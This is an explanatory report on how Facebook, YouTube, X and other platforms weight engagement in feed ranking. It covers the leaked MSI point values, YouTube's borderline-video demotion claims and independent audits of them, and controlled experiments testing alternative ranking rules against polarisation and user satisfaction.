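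These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their attacks on opponents. Politics was also changing for other reasons. A security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain that increase. But parties in several countries described the same incentive, and the formula would create it because harsh attacks draw long comments and reshares, each worth up to 30 points. Republicans in the United States had a different complaint. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, said "healthy" was a euphemism for reducing the spread of conservative videos, though he dated the decline to mid-2017, before MSI.

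Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone rejected the claim that MSI caused polarisation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," he told the Journal, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is a fair answer to that claim, but the internal researchers had made a narrower one, that the change rewarded negative posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed.

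### The weight of an angry reaction

The leak also shows how Facebook revised one weight over several years. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, traced the value of the "angry" emoji:

| Date | Value in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook set the original value because it reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like and suggests a stronger impression. An employee warned at the time that this could favour controversial posts. In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the system would then show them more of it.

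By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed giving each emotion its own weight, but the company held back, partly because it did not want to judge which emotions were worth more. One employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Later research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. A July 2020 planning document quoted by Metz shows that staff also asked the communications department whether a value of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

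After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report the sizes of these effects. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and stopped counting one-character comments, so the change to the angry emoji may not account for all of the improvement. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed, as Goodhart's law would predict.

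Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline misled readers, because Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five new reactions, not just anger. The numbers support the objection. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. The weight on anger could matter only because angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts.

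Other parts of the formula may have mattered more. Facebook let the weight on live video go as high as 600, which, according to one document, helped low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as high as a billion, so a harmful post could stay at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score as a penalty.

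### Civic and health posts

Some of the strongest internal criticism concerned reshares. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. They focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could rise in someone's feed because it was likely to cause arguments among people they had never met, whereas the 2017 research concerned friendships.

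Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

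This sentence is the clearest evidence in the leak of how the team metric worked. Staff had proposed a fix because they thought part of MSI was doing harm, and the company would judge the fix by its effect on MSI. Using a metric this way makes it hard to correct, because removing worthless interactions counts as a loss. Facebook could argue that it needed some check on changes that might also remove conversations people valued, but MSI did not distinguish those conversations from worthless interactions.

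In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

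### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried a measure that did not count interactions. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described these experiments almost a year before the Haugen leak. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be rated bad. As with a satisfaction survey, it trained a model to predict the answers for other posts, and it ranked posts lower if people would probably call them bad for the world. But the answers reflected users' views of a post's effect on society, which may be quite different from how much they enjoyed it.

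The team first tried a strong demotion, which made objectionable posts less visible. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary quoted in The New York Times. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved this version.

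Without knowing the size of either effect, outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large benefit to avoid a tiny loss of visits or the reverse. Sessions may also have fallen because the model was removing posts people had good reason to want. Either version of the model would have been consistent with a statement that Facebook "demotes content users consider bad for the world".

### What outsiders could tell before the leak

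The direction of the MSI change was public from the start. The day after the announcement, Axios (2018) reported that Facebook was moving from time spent to engagement such as comments, which was a good description. Berke (2018), who took notes at a Facebook webinar for publishers that February, recorded that exchanges between two people would count more than exchanges between a person and a page, that a share was one of the stronger signals, and that tagging someone did not count. Facebook gave the publishers no numbers. Outsiders could also see some of the results. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns rose after the change, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

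Outside readers could not work out from public sources how Facebook defined meaningful social interactions (MSI). In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) reconstructed the system from public posts and the investor call. He correctly identified MSI as both a goal for product teams and part of the ranking algorithm, and noted how little Facebook had documented about it. But he relied on Zuckerberg's description and concluded that the company measured MSI through user surveys. The leaked scale in fact adds up logged actions, and Facebook used surveys mainly to help set the weights. He also took the 5% fall in time spent as a sign that MSI had a strong weight, but earlier video changes caused that fall.

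With the point values, outsiders could check specific statements. For example, "a little more than likes" had meant five times as much. They could also work out how much the closeness discount offset a long argument, and compare Facebook's public assurances with its internal decisions. In written answers to US senators in April 2021, Facebook (2021) said that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content, and that staff assessments did not depend on any single metric. Stepanov's memo, written a year earlier, suggests that one metric could stop a product launch, which the senators had no way of knowing. The memo doesn't directly contradict Facebook's answer, because it concerns launches rather than staff assessments.

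The leaked record also has gaps. The technology site Gizmodo published 37 of the ranking documents, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the site left out two parts of an internal series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. The point values are also old, since Facebook revised the formula several times in 2020 and said in 2021 that it was continually updating it.

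When the documents came out, Facebook did not publish the weight it gave each kind of engagement, often saying that doing so would help people with bad intentions. But its spokeswoman Dani Lever confirmed that the angry reaction still counted for zero, and said MSI's goal was to encourage conversations between family and friends. Meta now publishes general explanations of its ranking and a regular list of the most-seen posts on Facebook, the *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Its companion guide names views and viewers as the report's primary metric. These figures measure a post's reach, but not how much of that reach came from comments, reshares or the closeness of the people involved.

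## What did YouTube mean by "quality watch time" and "responsibility"?

By 2019, YouTube had an internal metric called "quality watch time", similar to Facebook's point values. Facebook's values became public through a leak, but YouTube has never published a definition of its metric. YouTube did describe one part of what it called its responsibility work, the demotion of "borderline" videos, and several groups of researchers have tried to check the results.

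### Watch time and the tabloid videos

In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, later YouTube's vice president of engineering, sent the company's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". He wanted YouTube to stop judging itself by the number of views. Stray quotes his account from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2017). Goodrow reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Because he equated watch time with happiness, no result could have shown that it measured happiness poorly.

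YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company also set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2%, and they found about 150 in 2016 alone.

YouTube stopped recommending "trashy, tabloid-style videos", such as "World's Worst Parents", which had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on the stove. Three weeks after the change, watch time was down by 0.5%. YouTube kept the policy, and within three months watch time in the affected group had risen above its earlier level. In a later post, the company put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

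A two-week test, like the one Meta ran on its return survey, would have ended while watch time was still down. Goodrow says YouTube accepted the drop because the policy was better for viewers. The episode doesn't show what the company would have done if watch time had stayed down.

### The two metrics of 2019

Bergen and Shaw's Bloomberg report *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (2019) described two metrics that YouTube had introduced in the previous two years. The first was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and posting comments. The second, quality watch time, was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people watching. Executives had also begun to talk about rewarding videos according to a rubric for "responsibility". The reporters' sources, who asked not to be named, were familiar with the plans.

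YouTube used such metrics as goals for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay. According to the same sources, the two new ones also affected search results, advertising and what creators earned. Yet the company had not settled how quality watch time worked or told creators how it would affect them. Creators had reason to worry because, after advertisers began a boycott in March 2017, YouTube had removed ads from videos it considered questionable, and some channels had lost millions of dollars. Their owners complained that the rules were opaque and that harmless videos had also lost ads.

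YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics. A spokeswoman said only that "there are many metrics that we use to measure success", and the company didn't say whether it had given up watch time. Two months later, a spokesperson told Sky News that YouTube no longer used watch time as a metric, according to Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*, a list of the company's replies to its critics. But YouTube's later post on recommendations still lists watch time as a signal. Both statements could be true if YouTube had dropped watch time as a team metric but kept it in the ranking, though the company didn't explain what it meant.

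Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, saw a problem with any responsibility score based on viewers' feedback. It would work against extremist videos only if their viewers disliked them, and the people who choose to watch them mostly don't. She pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Surveying viewers would have the same weakness, because loyal fans also tend to give glowing answers.

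Feedback can mislead in the other direction too. In December 2018, huge numbers of people pressed "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year to protest its policies for creators. A score that counted those clicks would have recorded the protest as a judgement of the video. An organised group could use dislikes in the same way against any creator it opposed.

YouTube reports in a later post that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers. This doesn't contradict Lewis, because a video can please nearly everyone who seeks it out and almost nobody else. Viewers can be satisfied with false videos, so YouTube lets a separate judgement of quality override their feedback.

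### How YouTube identifies borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the 9/11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. People could still find these videos through search, and subscribers to a channel might still see its videos recommended.

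The system uses human raters and machine learning in sequence:

1. Outside evaluators watch a video and judge its quality. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a company post from December 2019, puts the number of opinions at up to nine per video, with doctors assessing medical claims.
2. They consider whether the video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm.
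3. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation.
4. Engineers train a classifier on these judgements and apply it to all videos. The recommender then demotes those it classifies as borderline.

A parallel score for "authoritativeness" covers such things as the speaker's expertise and reputation, and YouTube promotes high-scoring videos on news and information topics.

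YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* explains that the raters train on the public guidelines Google uses for search results. The guidelines don't include YouTube's method for combining the answers, the score that makes a video borderline or the classifier's error rate. When Gizmodo asked for a definition of "borderline" in 2019, a spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies," and said the company relied on the evaluators for that. But YouTube wrote the questions and chose how to act on the answers. The category also varied with the audience. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, Google added "low-quality content that may result in a poor user experience" to the list of what it demoted.

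### The 70% claim

In June 2019 YouTube announced that watch time of such content from recommendations had fallen by half. In December it raised the figure to 70%, after more than 30 changes to the system. According to a footnote, the 70% figure compares the average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January, when YouTube first took action. It covers only the United States, and only recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

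YouTube did not say how many hours of viewing the percentage started from or how it counted borderline videos. The second omission matters more, because counting them with the same classifier used to demote them could overstate the fall. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline videos in January, and the classifier recognised half of that viewing as borderline. If demotion cut the recognised half from 50 hours to 15, the measured fall would be 70%. The unrecognised half would still be 50 hours, so the true total would have fallen from 100 hours to 65, or by 35%. YouTube may have used a sounder method, such as having people rate a random sample of what viewers watched.

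Spokespeople also changed the unit. The December post refers to watch time, but in a February 2021 statement to USA Today, which Mozilla's list includes, they claimed a 70% drop in views. The two measures can differ considerably if people watch some videos for longer than others. Mozilla pointed out that YouTube had released no data for either version. Thompson (2020), in the Wired article *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, likewise concluded that nobody outside the company could confirm the claims.

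YouTube later added a target of keeping views of borderline videos from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. People watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day at the time, so 0.5% would be about five million hours a day if borderline videos were of ordinary length.

### An outside check

The most thorough outside test is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Guillaume Chaslot is a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommendation system. From October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels every day and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and analysed more than eight million recommendations from 15 months of data.

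They then built their own classifier to detect conspiracy theories. It used each video's transcript, title and description, its top 200 comments, and measures of the comments' tone, such as toxicity. The comments' wording had the most weight in the final model, at 52%. The researchers tested the classifier on 340 hand-labelled videos. It found 86% of the conspiratorial videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. To allow for errors, they counted only videos with a probability of being conspiratorial above 0.5 and multiplied each recommendation by that probability, so recommending a video rated 0.75 counted as three-quarters of a conspiracy recommendation.

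By this metric, nearly 10% of recommendations were conspiratorial at the peak in late 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, roughly 70% below the peak, before rising again. The researchers also calculated a version that gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, since more people see those. This weighted share peaked at almost 6%, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its measures.

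Conspiracy recommendations fell unevenly across subjects. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations of videos about the three subjects YouTube had named, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Videos about aliens building the pyramids or secret government technology continued to appear. The combined share of conspiracy recommendations from ten channels fell from more than 20% before April 2019 to below 0.5%. The combined share from five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from below 0.5% to 25%. The researchers suspected that YouTube had placed some large channels on a list of trusted sources.

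Misclassification could explain part of that rise. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) reused the data in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* and found 28 "conspiracy" videos from mainstream news channels. Most were about unidentified flying objects, and some looked like errors, such as one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". The 28 were a tiny share of the 6,752 videos in the set, but a few videos on large channels can attract many recommendations.

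YouTube objected that the researchers had collected recommendations without logging in, which isn't how most people use the site, and that their choice of channels was subjective. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, reviewed the study for a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. He considered the study valid for tracking the rate of conspiracy recommendations over time, but not for measuring their effect on users.

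The study supports YouTube's claim that it substantially reduced some of these recommendations. It can't confirm or refute the 70%, because the two figures measure different things:

| | YouTube's claim | Faddoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Videos YouTube considers borderline or harmful misinformation | Videos a separate classifier rates as probably conspiratorial |
| Quantity | Watch time | Share of recommendations |
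| Viewers | US users, for channels they don't subscribe to | A simulated US visitor with no viewing history |
| Period | January to September–October 2019 | October 2018 to February 2020 |
| Result | 70% fall | 40% fall in the weighted share since the announcement |

The difference in content is the hardest to remove. Researchers could estimate watch time from a panel of volunteers, but they would still have to guess which videos YouTube had demoted. YouTube's classifier might have missed a video about alien pyramid builders, or YouTube might have decided to leave it alone. The researchers suggested that the rebound might have happened because creators had learned to evade the system, because YouTube had replaced manual work with automation, or because it had relaxed its criteria when engagement fell, but they had no way to tell which.

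### Different definitions give different results

Buntain and colleagues faced the same obstacle when they studied whether the change had affected sharing on other sites. Because YouTube does not identify demoted videos, they tried three substitute groups of videos and used mainstream news as a comparison. They searched about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the January announcement. For each group, they used a statistical model to estimate whether sharing had jumped or changed direction after that date.

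| Videos counted | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Those that Faddoul and colleagues had labelled conspiratorial | Falling by about 0.7% a day | Falling by about 0.7% a day |
| Everything from 80 channels that specialise in such videos | No significant change | About 16% higher |
| Everything from politically extreme channels in the "Alternative Influence Network" | Falling by about 0.3% a day | Falling by about 0.3% a day |
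| Mainstream news | Rising | Rising |

Supporters of YouTube's policy could cite the first row, and critics could cite the second. The channels may have switched to milder videos, which would arguably be a success. Or the recommender may have replaced the demoted videos with the next most similar ones, often from the same channels. Buntain and colleagues could not tell which had happened without knowing what YouTube demoted and what it showed instead. Because they measured shares rather than views, they also couldn't rule out that people watched the videos as much as before.

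They cite another check, in which researchers at Queensland University of Technology found a far larger fall than YouTube's own figure. In a sample of 3.6 million videos, the Alternative Influence Network's share of recommendations dropped from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% later that month, a fall of about 95%.

### Later audits

Later researchers studied real users, which answers one of YouTube's objections. The ADL (2021), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, reported that 9% of participants in a national study had watched at least one video from an extremist channel. On those videos, 29% of the recommendations were for more of the same kind. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023), a blog post, summarises a peer-reviewed study of 1,181 people in which 6% watched extremist videos, and most of those viewers had deliberately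 subscribed to the channels. This is some evidence that recommendations weren't leading large numbers of people to extremism. But the study had no data from before the 2019 changes, so it can't show whether they were the reason. The 70% claim wouldn't cover recommendations from channels these subscribers already followed.

Mozilla instead asked volunteers in 2021 to report videos they regretted watching. They were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. YouTube questioned how Mozilla defined "regrettable" and said it couldn't check the results without the full data, according to The Next Web (2021). Fortune (2021) also criticised the loose definition and the small sample. These objections are reasonable and apply equally to YouTube's own figures for borderline videos.

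Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing YouTube against a rule it has published. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) did this for election misinformation, auditing searches, homepages and the videos that play next for users with different political leanings. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) took another approach, using simulated users that watched misinformation and then videos debunking it. It compared its results with those of an earlier audit to see whether promised changes had appeared. Both methods work without YouTube's list of borderline videos, but they can't measure how the company treats that category as a whole.

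Such work has also become harder. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube's data API no longer offers functions that many earlier audits relied on. Researchers can still simulate visitors, as in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), where automated browsers each open 20 news articles and then collect homepage recommendations. These browsers aren't logged in, so YouTube could raise the same objection as in 2020.

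### What YouTube says about responsibility now

YouTube does publish one clearly defined responsibility metric, the Violative View Rate, which is the estimated percentage of views that go to videos that break the site's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that reviewers judge a random sample of views, and the company commissioned the consultancy Analysis Group to review the statistical method. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, from April 2021, calls it "the primary metric used to measure our responsibility work". At the end of 2020, the rate was 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views per 10,000.

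This rate had also fallen by more than 70% since 2017, which makes it easy to confuse with the claim about borderline videos. But borderline videos are by definition within the rules, so they don't count towards it. The rate also depends on the rules. If YouTube permitted something it had previously banned, the rate would fall even if people watched the same videos.

A guide that YouTube published in 2021 lists "responsibility signals" as a factor in recommendations. It gives measures for appeal, engagement and satisfaction, such as click-through rate, average view duration and surveys, but for responsibility it gives only the aim of reducing borderline and misleading videos, with no measure. YouTube still listed the raters' criteria on its website in early 2022, and in June 2025 it still promised on a page about misinformation to "reduce recommendations of borderline content".

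The current page on recommendations no longer uses the word "borderline" and gives no measured result. YouTube says it considers a channel's "reputation" and "quality", and that outside evaluators help it understand how an average viewer might perceive a video, which is a different question from whether the video is accurate or harmful. The help page for creators gives viewer satisfaction as a goal and doesn't mention responsibility. YouTube may still demote the same videos as in 2019, but outsiders can no longer tell from its public description of recommendations.

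## How much does the choice of metric change what people see and feel?

Researchers who checked YouTube's claims had to guess which videos the company was demoting. Researchers can avoid guessing by writing the ranking rule themselves, or by collecting what two rules would show the same person. Since 2023 several teams have done this, mostly with browser extensions that read or rearrange a feed before the user sees it. In their experiments, a new rule often changed a feed's content a great deal but changed people's attitudes only a little.

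### Engagement compared with stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared three ways of choosing ten tweets for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order, reporting for each one the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see more tweets like it.

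The researchers then built a third, hypothetical feed from the last answer. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the "stated preference" feed.

The table compares Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

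| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing party | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

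Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, so engagement was a fair guide to what they wanted. But it failed on politics, where the ranking chose much angrier tweets that users said they wanted less.

The stated preference feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the feeds. A platform that switched from optimizing for engagement to optimizing for satisfaction could therefore truthfully report less hostility while showing people less of what their opponents think.

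The answers had only three values, so many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

The stated preference results were exploratory. The feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and people who rate every tweet behave differently from people who scroll.

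### Feeds and users' own values

A feed can also be judged by how well it matches a person's broader values. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and compared their values with those expressed in their feeds. They used a standard psychological list of 19 values, including tradition, caring and concern for nature, and had a language model label the values in each post. They then tested which posts X's "For You" feed favoured from the accounts users followed.

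People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a user's values and those in the available posts was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order of priority and −1 the reverse. The correlation between a user's values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15. X's ranking favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

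Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in the kinds of engagement that X counts. Likes and reposts correlated with users' values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies barely correlated with them for Republicans (0.06) and did not for Democrats (−0.07), probably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues report that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, compared with ten times in its 2026 code.

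If this explanation is right, the problem is less engagement itself than the weight given to one form of it. But the evidence is thin, since the researchers had only 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers call for an experiment to test the mechanism.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a remedy based on the same theory of values. Users set a weight for each value they cared about, and software ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. This is good evidence that users can steer a feed by explicit values when given the controls, but it doesn't establish that they would keep using the controls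 or be happier with the result after a month.

### Ranking by a political goal

A platform could also rank posts by a goal for society, such as less hostility between political parties. Stanford researchers tried this in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), using what they called a "societal objective function". They turned an existing survey measure from political science into instructions for a language model, then ranked posts by the model's ratings. The measure covers eight anti-democratic attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

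*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, includes the instructions given to a model for scoring posts on support for partisan violence. A post scores 1 if it contains no support for violence, name-calling or exaggeration, 2 if it contains name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence, and 3 if it contains all three. These instructions don't determine a score for a calmly worded call for violence, and they give a 2 to an insult that has nothing to do with violence. Outsiders can find such gaps only because the researchers published the wording. The researchers report that the model nevertheless reproduced experts' ratings accurately, and that feeds ranked this way reduced partisan animosity in online experiments.

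Those experiments used a fixed set of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) applied the method to people's real feeds on X. A browser extension classed a political post as polarising if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and added some to the feed of another. Each group had its own control group.

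| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling, 0–100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling, 0–100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The near-symmetry of the two columns makes a causal effect more believable. So does the finding that about three-quarters of participants noticed no change, since people who don't know what a study has altered can't easily give the answers the researchers hope for. But the effects on warmth are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group, and the emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. The study also included only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller.

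Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would probably be small. But they had too little data to establish this. People who saw more polarising posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A company that weighs changes of a fraction of a percent would need far more data to detect them.

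In earlier experiments, by contrast, academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds in 2020 and found no effect on polarisation. But a chronological feed changes everything at once and doesn't single out hostile posts. Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that users who moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports that moving in the opposite direction had no comparable effect, and that the study covered nearly 5,000 people over seven weeks in 2023. If exposure has lasting effects,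 a null result from switching the algorithm off doesn't show that it was harmless.

### Five rules on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

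| Alternative | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
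| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Wellbeing, empathy and support for political violence did not change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

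Users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of "Add News" (−0.068) and "Challenging Stereotypes" (−0.064). Both brought in posts from accounts that people did not follow. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" did, without a significant drop in reported good experiences.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The subtitle's claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" therefore fits X better than the other two. The result for X matters to companies because, if an outside team could both reduce polarisation and increase use, X's own ranking had not reached the point where improving one meant worsening the other.

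Stray and colleagues could change only what people saw on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. About 17,000 people installed the extension and 3,739 completed the last survey, but dropout rates were similar in every group. The team also tested ten main outcomes, so the polarisation result, which only just passes the usual 5% threshold, is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only outcome tested. However, the estimates for all five alternatives pointed in the same direction.

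The team also had trouble with its own proxies. It had planned to reward posts for "nuance", but dropped that classifier because it mostly detected long comments. It also dropped a profanity classifier that too often flagged constructive posts. A company that said it was promoting nuance but kept such a classifier private might be promoting long comments instead.

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues had more control because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds. They assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, one ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its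 users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

The third feed demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and favoured constructive dialogue. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of commercial ranking formulas, which include many other terms.

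### What platform staff have learned

Companies have run far more experiments than academics, and for much longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists the points that 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, agreed on at a day-long workshop, with the public evidence for each.

Studies of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter found that engagement ranking keeps people using a platform. In the 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when users got a largely chronological feed. Twitter had kept some users on chronological feeds since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

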